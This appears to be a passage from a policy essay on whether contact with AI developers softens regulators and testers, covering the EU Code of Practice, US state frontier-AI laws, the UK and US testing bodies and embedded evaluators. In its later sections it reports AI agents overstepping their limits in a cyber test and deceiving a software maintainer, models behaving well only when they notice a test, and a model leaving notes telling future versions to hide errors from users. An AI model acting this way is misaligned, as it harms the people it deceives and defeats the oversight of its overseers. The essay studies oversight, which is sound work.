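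Some of the cases should name a developer that researchers choose at random. If officials object less often when the case names a company they know well, even though the stated risk is the same, loyalty is a more likely explanation than knowledge of that company's safety record. Other questions should have answers that researchers can check within months, such as whether testers will get past a new model's safeguards in under ten hours. These questions would show whether officials with more contact become more accurate or only more confident.

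The survey would also need a good measure of contact. Officials may not remember how many meetings they attended, so calendars would be more reliable. Researchers should record whether an official met safety staff or lobbyists, who chose the evidence, and whether the official could examine the raw results. They should also ask the same questions of officials who rarely meet developers, because events such as the release of ChatGPT can change everyone's views at once.

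A study of AI officials would have few participants, which would make small differences hard to detect. Suppose it compared 50 officials in regular contact with developers and 50 without, using a single yes-or-no question that divides opinion evenly. The difference between the groups would have to be about 28 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers could detect smaller differences by giving each official many cases and comparing the answers with that official's earlier ones.

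Researchers would also need to keep questioning officials who leave. If the most worried ones resign, those who remain will be less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

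## Who writes the criteria for acceptable AI risk

A survey like that would measure how much risk officials themselves are willing to accept. But under the main laws on advanced AI, the developer writes the criterion for acceptable risk, and officials check whether it has justified that criterion or kept to it, rather than simply applying their own limit. A decision that looks lenient may therefore result from the law, and an official who had never met a developer might have had to make the same decision.

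### How a developer sets its own limit in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but sets no limit on how much risk may remain. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show it another way. Meta refused to sign, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

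CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable but have to fix it in advance. A signatory does this in five steps:

1. It identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.
2. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a label such as "moderate".
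3. It defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and explains why using them keeps the risk acceptable. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers.
4. It adds a safety margin.
5. It goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it restricts or withholds the model, adds safeguards and starts again.

Suppose a developer worries that its next model will help amateurs break into company networks. It builds 50 simulated break-ins and decides that ordinary safeguards are enough if the model completes fewer than 20% of them. If the model completes 20% to 50%, the developer will block hacking requests and monitor users. Above 50%, it won't release the model to the public.

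The developer then has to justify the 20%. It might argue that a model below that threshold has at most a 1% chance of causing a serious attack within a year, and that a 1% risk is worth taking for such a useful product. The first claim is a risk estimate and the second is a risk tolerance. An official who sees only the 20% can't tell whether the developer chose it because it thinks an attack is unlikely or because it is willing to accept a higher risk of one.

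The safety margin has to allow for testers who fail to draw out everything the model can do, for improvements after release, and for users who get around the safeguards. Suppose the developer sets the margin at eight percentage points and treats any score above 12% as reaching the 20% line. The model completes 7 of the 50 break-ins, or 14%. It would have passed without the margin, but with it the developer has to add the stronger safeguards and assess the risk again.

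An official could still object that eight points is too little. A model that scored 12% would pass, but with 50 exercises its true success rate could be as high as 24% (the top of a 95% confidence interval). With 200 exercises, the top of the interval would be about 17%. The eight-point margin would then cover chance error in the tests and leave three points for everything else.

### What officials can question

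The developer gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of adopting it, and a report on each model, normally by the time of release. In the report, the developer has to justify accepting the risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also include all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test, and officials can ask for more.

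These rules would have stopped the developer in the earlier example from showing officials only four clean tests out of the ten it ran. However, the developer still decides which tests to run and is the first to judge which results are relevant.

Officials don't have to accept what they receive, because following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of complying with the Act. The Commission could start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for developers to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards. Officials probably learned a lot from that year of helping companies comply, but Adair Turner criticised bank supervisors for the same kind of joint problem-solving.

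Officials have no number of their own. If one of them thinks 20% is too high, the Code contains no lower figure to cite. The official can compare the developer's framework with those of its competitors, since each framework has to be "state-of-the-art", but the industry largely sets that standard.

The experts who led the drafting also worried that the AI Office's safety unit was understaffed. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended expanding it to 100 people and warned that its staff faced so many urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments in frontier AI. Officials with so little time rely more on the developer's explanation. The drafters cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Recruiting the same way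 would give the AI Office staff who can challenge a developer's tests, but also more staff with friends at the companies.

### Who helped to draft the Code

The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The drafting took nine months, and almost 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists several channels for feedback, including a survey and special workshops for the companies that provide models.

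In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the workshops let companies talk directly to the chairs, while other participants mostly had to vote on questions through an online tool. The Commission had already published its reason for the workshops, which was that the companies are the Code's main addressees. It promised to share the minutes with all participants.

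The companies know which tests are practical, so the Commission's reason is a good argument for meeting them, but a weaker one for giving their critics less time with the chairs.

It is harder to show that the workshops changed the Code. Civil-society groups objected that the drafters had downgraded risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Under the final version, developers have to consider these risks but largely decide whether a particular one counts as systemic. That suits the companies, but it also has a legal explanation. The chairs understood the Act to mean that systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much simpler software can discriminate. Researchers could check for influence by comparing successive drafts with the workshop minutes and looking for changes that only the companies had requested.

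Contact has continued since then through a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where companies that signed the Code can discuss with officials how to apply it. Public-interest groups don't have the kind of seat there that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. These discussions could change what officials accept as a good justification even if the Code's wording stays the same.

The EU's scientific panel of up to 60 experts is a partial counterweight. It can alert the Commission to a dangerous model and ask it to demand information from a developer. Its members must be independent of AI providers, take instructions from no one, and publish a declaration of their interests. These rules should keep out people like the FDA committee members who sat on a sponsor's advisory board. They are less useful against cultural capture, because a declaration of interests won't show that an expert trained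 alongside the developers' staff and shares their sense of what is reasonable.

### Three American states, one template

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

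| Law | Limits the risk | Developer must follow its own framework | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | No, but signatories must justify their limit | Yes, for signatories | External evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes, since January 2026 | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes, from January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, from January 2028 | Annual audit from January 2028 |

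The states do specify how severe a harm has to be. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law covers any such risk that is "foreseeable and material" but does not specify how likely a catastrophe can be before a developer has to withhold a model.

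An official who enforces this law perfectly can end up punishing the more cautious developer. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that completes more than 20% of the simulated break-ins, another sets its limit at 40%, and both release a model that scores 30%. The first has broken its own framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). The second has complied with its framework, although its model is just as dangerous. A developer that expects this outcome has a reason to promise less.

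The European rules are somewhat better in this respect, because officials can ask the second developer to justify its 40%.

Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter rules than their states ended up with. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis calls SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed it on the understanding that the legislature would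 amend it. The amendments brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul had a point, since reasonable people can disagree about what makes a risk unreasonable. But the amendments left the thresholds to the developers instead of replacing the vague standard with a precise one. New York's legislators were open about where the idea came from, writing into the law that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice".

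Illinois is the only state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

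Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result rules out the crudest deals, but an auditor known for being lenient could still attract more clients, as in Gujarat before the reform. The Senate's version doesn't provide for random assignment of auditors or repeat measurements by a second team, and it doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client.

The audit also covers only whether the developer has complied with the law, including its own framework. In the example above, an auditor could accurately report that the developer with the 40% limit had complied fully, but a minister or journalist might easily take this to mean that the model was safe.

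Other governments are considering more independent arrangements. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would have the US government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea. Licensing would let officials remove a lenient auditor, although developers would still choose their auditors from the licensed ones.

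### When Anthropic changed its criterion

When the law relies on developers' own criteria, a developer can change the standard that officials apply without persuading any of them. Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how this might happen.

Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had included a promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code's rule on thresholds with version 2.2 of that policy, from May 2025, and with four other developers' frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

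One can defend this without claiming that the models had become safer. If a careful company pauses while less careful ones carry on, the public may be no better off. But this argument changes the question from whether a model is safe enough to whether releasing it makes the world more dangerous than it would otherwise be. A company can answer no to the second question even when its model is very dangerous, as long as a rival has one too.

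No public source shows that officials' expectations changed when Anthropic's did. No AI Office guidance, statement by a state attorney general or change in the government testing bodies' published methods seems to treat a competitor's lead as a reason to accept more risk. Illinois passed its law five months after Anthropic's change, using essentially the same template that California had adopted five months before the change. But that template never included a duty to pause, so its reuse doesn't show whether views on pausing had changed. Officials also rarely publish what they expect of developers, so their expectations could have changed without any public record.

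The change may not have had much legal effect either. Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's law in December 2025, so dropping a promise from its voluntary policy didn't necessarily alter what California can enforce. A developer also doesn't need permission to change a framework that the law covers, and only has to publish the new version and its reasons.

Europe may provide a better test. Anthropic signed the Code, which allows a developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable and states no exception for companies that have fallen behind. If a signatory argues that a risk is acceptable because a competitor is already imposing it on the public, officials will have to decide whether that justifies the risk. Their decision would show how much risk they tolerate more clearly than anything they have published so far.

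Standards could also shift as developers copy one another. All three states require developers to describe how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". If several large companies drop a commitment, it stops being part of the consensus, and an official who compares one company's framework with those of its competitors will find nothing unusual. Outside groups also influence the consensus. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework that draws on both the Code and SB 53 and explains how METR interprets some of the Code's vaguer requirements. A useful template probably improves the weakest frameworks, but it may also give officials fewer differences to ask about.

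### Telling deference from drift

Officials who apply a developer's criterion because the law tells them to are deferring to the developer, but their own judgement hasn't changed. California's legislators chose this approach openly, in a bill their own staff described as light-touch. They may have chosen it because AI changes quickly and they didn't trust themselves to write a good threshold. Companies and investors had also lobbied hard against SB 1047, so Stigler's theory of political support could explain the outcome. Neither explanation depends on regulators having grown comfortable with the people they regulate.

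Deference of this kind should affect every official equally from their first day. If contact is what makes officials lenient, the leniency should vary between officials or companies under the same law, and it should appear where officials have a choice:

- The AI Office may let a developer deliver most of its report on a model up to 15 business days late if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith. Officials who know the company's staff may find that easier to believe.
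- Developers in New York have to send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of AI every three months, or on another schedule that they request and officials accept.
- New York's new office can also make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, explain, so its staff could tighten or loosen some requirements without going back to the legislature.
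- State attorneys general decide which violations to pursue.

Researchers could compare how officials treat companies that submit similar documents but have had different amounts of contact with them. A familiar company may get more extensions because it has been reliable, so researchers would also need to check whether its late reports turned out to be accurate. The law that New York's office will enforce takes effect in January 2027. If the office records the reasons for its decisions from the start, researchers will be able to see how its staff judged developers before working with them for years.

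## The record of the British and American AI testing bodies

New York's office won't enforce its law until January 2027, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has existed since 2023 and its American counterpart since 2024. Their staff have known the developers long enough that the contact could have affected their judgement. Neither body can approve or block a model, so evidence of any effect has to come from what they publish, what they leave out, and how politicians use their results.

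### What AISI gets from developers

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories and that only legislation could change this. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark answered for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

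The companies' goodwill lets the AI Security Institute (AISI) switch off the filters that stop ordinary users from misusing a model. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the institute a "trusted testing partner". Its website also lists tests of companies' internal monitoring systems, joint research with Anthropic, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI assesses safeguards in close collaboration with the companies and suggests improvements (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the people who suggest these improvements also judge the repaired safeguards later.

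The public sees much less. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI's first trends report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models but presented aggregated results. These can show how fast models are improving, but not which company's model did worst.

The British government funds AISI, whose annual budget seems to be $80–90 million. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan, which makes AISI's funding almost six times as large.

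Shared background is a more likely source of bias than money. By early 2024 the British AISI had recruited leaders from DeepMind, and it has hired from other laboratories since. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes its researchers as working away from the conflicts of interest they would face in industry. Their salaries do not create such conflicts, but researchers who came from a laboratory probably keep much of their sense of which risks are normal.

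### A smaller centre in Washington

The American institute began on similar terms. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed non-binding agreements that gave it access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The Trump administration later reorganised the institute as CAISI, now CAISSI.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to CAISI calling itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She accepts that its security tests may be rigorous but doesn't think they are independent of the industry. Staff with this role have to both help companies deal with the government and find fault with their products.

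The centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, according to Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But AISI has more than three times as many staff.

The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Leniency among American testers could explain this, but CAISI's team is a third of the size of AISI's and would probably find less anyway, the companies choose what to list, and the government may have kept some of CAISI's findings secret.

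### Losing access and getting it back

In June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among the few bodies that could examine Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Less than three months later, AISI lost its early access to Anthropic's next model.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations only. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro. Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The company said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that week.

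On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

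The White House then reversed its position. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of the reversal on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1. Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it on 12 October. He said a recent summit with King Charles had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

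It is still uncertain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. In early September it looked like the company's own choice, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported it that way. A month later, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributed the decision to the White House request. Stan, following Politico, writes more cautiously that Anthropic appears to have agreed to the request so far. The American official's claim of a consistent policy is also hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Astra, unless American testers had already finished testing that model.

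AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that its "trusted relationships" allowed it to test the most important new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. But those relationships didn't get AISI early access to Mythos 5.1, and British ministers had to negotiate the return of its access. AISI therefore has reason to avoid offending the American government as well as the companies. If it ever softened a finding, it could be doing so for either of them or for those ministers.

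Some evidence suggests that British officials spoke more calmly in public than in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times story, describes alarm in Whitehall and inside AISI over Mythos 5.1, and says the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access. In public, officials played down the impact and stressed Britain's close cooperation with the United States. But this was diplomacy about access to models, and it doesn't show that AISI has played down a model's dangers.

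### Criticism that reached the public

AISI has published several findings that embarrass developers. If developers had managed to silence it, such findings should be missing, especially when developers have most to lose.

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests. It had run the test 122 times with seven models, and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Around this time Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a lot to lose from bad publicity.

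But this disclosure doesn't prove much about AISI's independence, because the institute probably couldn't have kept the incident secret. Outsiders had seen the agent's activity, and AISI had to notify GitHub, which hosted the project. Anthropic and OpenAI had also recently reported similar incidents, so AISI wasn't contradicting them.

AISI's report on Astra is better evidence. On 28 September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Because the attacks were simulated, no outsider would have noticed if AISI had withheld the result. AISI also published it four days after Politico revealed the White House request, when AISI had good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

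However, AISI had tested Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. If AISI already had this result by then, the public learned of it more than three weeks after the release, too late to influence it. Ordinary checking and drafting could explain the delay, or AISI could have held the result back out of consideration for OpenAI.

In October, AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The improvement could have come from better training, which would be reassuring, or from the models noticing that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside a test. Cultural capture should lead officials to interpret ambiguous evidence as the developer does, so an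 open disagreement about interpretation is stronger evidence against capture than a report of a fault.

The vulnerabilities that AISI finds before release are weaker evidence. It has found dozens, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the companies credit it for some of them. This shows that the testers are competent and tell developers bad news. But a developer usually wants to know about a fault it can still fix, so reporting one puts little strain on the relationship. Telling ministers that a company shouldn't release a finished model at all would be a harder test.

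De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, and most of those organisations had presumably published nothing to offend Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic did not withhold the model to punish AISI for the August report, although the timing fits. AISI's staff may still have wondered whether it did, and even a mistaken suspicion could make them more cautious about their next report.

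### What the published reports can't show

Testers can soften a finding without hiding it. For example, they might write in a draft that a model attacks systems it has no permission to touch, then write in the final version that the model sometimes exceeded its scope under permissive conditions. Both sentences could be true, but a minister would probably worry more about the first.

AISI's August report includes many caveats. AISI had switched off the companies' filters and given the agents internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat breaking the rules as necessary to finish the task. An honest report should include these facts, but they also make the models look less dangerous, so readers can't tell from the published text alone whether AISI included them for accuracy or to please the companies.

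OpenAI's published account of the same incident provides a limited check on AISI's. It adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits, which makes the behaviour look slightly worse. AISI's summary leaves this out and emphasises that nobody had specifically told the agents not to use the open internet in this way. AISI is very unlikely to have omitted the detail as a favour to OpenAI, since OpenAI published it anyway, and AISI also released a longer technical report. But the example shows how much a reader's impression can depend on which facts a summary includes.

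Outsiders also can't tell how many critical findings the AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't published. An institute that publishes three critical reports may have found serious faults in only three models, or in fifteen. The titles and summaries of AISI's posts up to late October 2026 name six Anthropic models, three OpenAI models and three Chinese ones, but none from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. Yet a minister told the Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. AISI may have found less to report in the other companies' models, it may discuss them only in longer documents or private briefings, or those companies may agree to less publicity.

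A change in risk tolerance would be even harder to see. Suppose AISI's testers would have urged ministers to object in 2024 if a model misbehaved in at least 1% of runs, but in 2026 would do so only at 10%. For a model that misbehaves in 5% of runs, they would publish the same result in both years, but would privately urge ministers to object only in 2024.

The August report contains a rare admission about acceptable risk. AISI had given the agents internet access because it judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Its monitoring didn't catch the behaviour as it happened. AISI already used stricter network controls in all its other evaluations.

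AISI's explanation suggests that its risk estimate was out of date, not that it knowingly accepted more danger. It hadn't expected agents to target real people. It also hadn't seen a need to forbid this explicitly, given that the models had undergone alignment training, which developers use to make models behave as intended. So the testers had relied to some extent on the developers' safety work. That may have been reasonable given how earlier models had behaved, and AISI notes that such test conditions were common across the field. But when testers in government and industry share practices, an assumption can go unchallenged even if nobody argues for it. A reviewer from another field might have asked why the agents had open access to the internet.

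### From test to decision in Washington

Any effect of contact on testers' judgement is harder to trace in the United States, because politicians seem to have made the major decisions largely without the testers.

The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director in April 2026. Officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, but Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of the company. The removal would be a safeguard against capture if the administration rejected anyone with recent ties to an AI company, but an exercise of political control if it minded only ties to a company it dislikes. It evidently had no general objection to people from the technology industry, since its first AI czar, David Sacks, came from venture capital.

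In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Some of CAISI's work still became public in late July, when Britain's AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it was behind the leading American models at cyber tasks. The American government may have been happy to see that result made public, but a single report, published by Britain, doesn't establish a pattern.

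CAISI kept testing during this period. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities of one of Anthropic's models, and his office seems to have tested that model days before the government imposed export restrictions on Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer, the decision to impose them resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. The centre was also only marginally involved in the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

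Journalists can't see everything that a president's advisers read, so CAISI's tests may have mattered more than this account suggests. But if the account is right, the testers becoming too lenient would have made little difference. Political control also didn't make the government lenient towards Anthropic, which temporarily lost its foreign users even though it had worked with the American testers since 2024.

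In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had publicly urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wanted to silence its testers probably wouldn't ask for this, although it might if it expected them to be lenient.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, as acting director. Critics quoted in the report feared that the White House might politicise the centre's work, and that its findings might be altered or muted to suit the technology industry.

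Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument is worth taking seriously because the centre's distance from the president was part of its problem in June. It had tested a model that the government was about to block, and hardly anyone seems to have used the results. Britain offers a precedent for closer ties, as AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer mentions such links when it describes AISI as the more influential of the two bodies.

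But AISI still publishes reports that outsiders can compare with what ministers say. If CAISSI reports informally to the White House and publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the president's staff followed its advice, ignored it or told it what to conclude. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required executive discretion and secrecy. A detailed description of a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, which justifies withholding particular details but doesn't explain why the centre stopped publishing its assessments altogether.

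Congress could give the centre influence in a more transparent way. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill, would write the centre's role into law, raise its annual funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Some legislators would prefer to put the centre in another department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with its safety work. A legal mandate would make the centre harder to sideline, but the White House could still ignore its advice.

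### Industry influence or political control

Industry influence means that a company gets a finding or decision changed to suit itself, while political control means that elected leaders or their appointees change it for their own reasons. A warning that disappears for either reason looks the same to the public. The two can overlap, because a company may persuade a president who then instructs the testers. Stigler would expect this, and business leaders did take part in the struggle over Mythos and Fable.

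No public evidence shows that a company asked the administration to stop CAISI's reports. It also isn't clear what reason the administration had. Several kinds of record would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Record | Sign of industry influence | Sign of political control |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts of a finding | The wording changes after a developer objects but offers no new evidence | The wording changes after comments from a political office |
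| The order to stop publishing | It repeats a company's complaint | It cites secrecy, foreign rivals or the president's policy |
| A full list of unpublished results | Results are missing when a company had most to lose | Results are missing for every company, or mainly for those the administration favours |
| Calendars and messages | A company contacts officials shortly before a change | Politicians give the instruction without hearing from a company |
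| Testers' advice beside the final decision | Testers recommend something milder than their own results support | Testers recommend one thing and politicians do another |

Some of these signs are ambiguous on their own. For instance, an official who wanted to please a company might cite national security in the order, so researchers would need to compare the order with the calendars and messages.

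The last record in the table would help most in finding out whether contact affects testers, because it shows where a decision changed. If CAISI's staff advised against releasing GPT-5.6 and the White House approved it anyway, meetings with OpenAI hadn't made the testers lenient. If they advised approval despite alarming results, their own judgement would need explaining. The same comparison would work in Britain, where AISI's advice to ministers is mostly private.

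Testers' advice could match their results and still reflect the developer's influence, since they may have chosen easier tests or interpreted the results generously. A second team with no ties to the developer could check for this by scoring the same transcripts without knowing the first team's conclusion.

Congress is well placed to obtain the American records. If members ask why the reports stopped, they will probably get a general answer about policy. They could instead request every assessment since 2024, with its drafts and accompanying advice, and have someone outside the administration choose which to examine in detail.

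## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Officials who can't examine a model themselves have to rely on people who can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a letter published afterwards by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories argued that the US government had only a limited view of what frontier models can do, and asked the Trump administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors.

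Contact with developers can also affect officials indirectly, through third-party evaluators. If an evaluator has become too lenient towards a developer, an official who has never met anyone from the company may still believe the evaluator's report. Embedded evaluators, who have continuing access inside a company, would spend far more time with developers than most officials do.

### The September pledges

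On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. According to Reuters, he wrote that they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also embed evaluators, with "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Later that month President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord doesn't specify how evaluators should carry it out. A company could therefore comply with the accord while giving evaluators much less than Amodei and Altman promised.

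Embedded evaluators, unlike the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent, work at the company's invitation and cannot punish it. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company and, within limits, the public.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators usually see a model shortly before its release. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got remote access to the finished model and to a variant called "railfree". It also got the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This is more than the public gets, but METR could learn little from it about how OpenAI trained the model or what the model did inside the company.

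Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, worries about this partly because a deceptive model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Training records may reveal the deception. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the final model could easily have missed this.

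*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even the best outside assessments of AI make less use of non-public information than audits in older industries do. The AI Security Institute has recommended testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training overtakes the previous best.

A longer stay can give evaluators more complete data, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their report on the incomplete set.

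Evaluators also need enough staff to use the access they get. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement the team considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about their release and speak directly to staff. But Anthropic wrote that many details were unsettled, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

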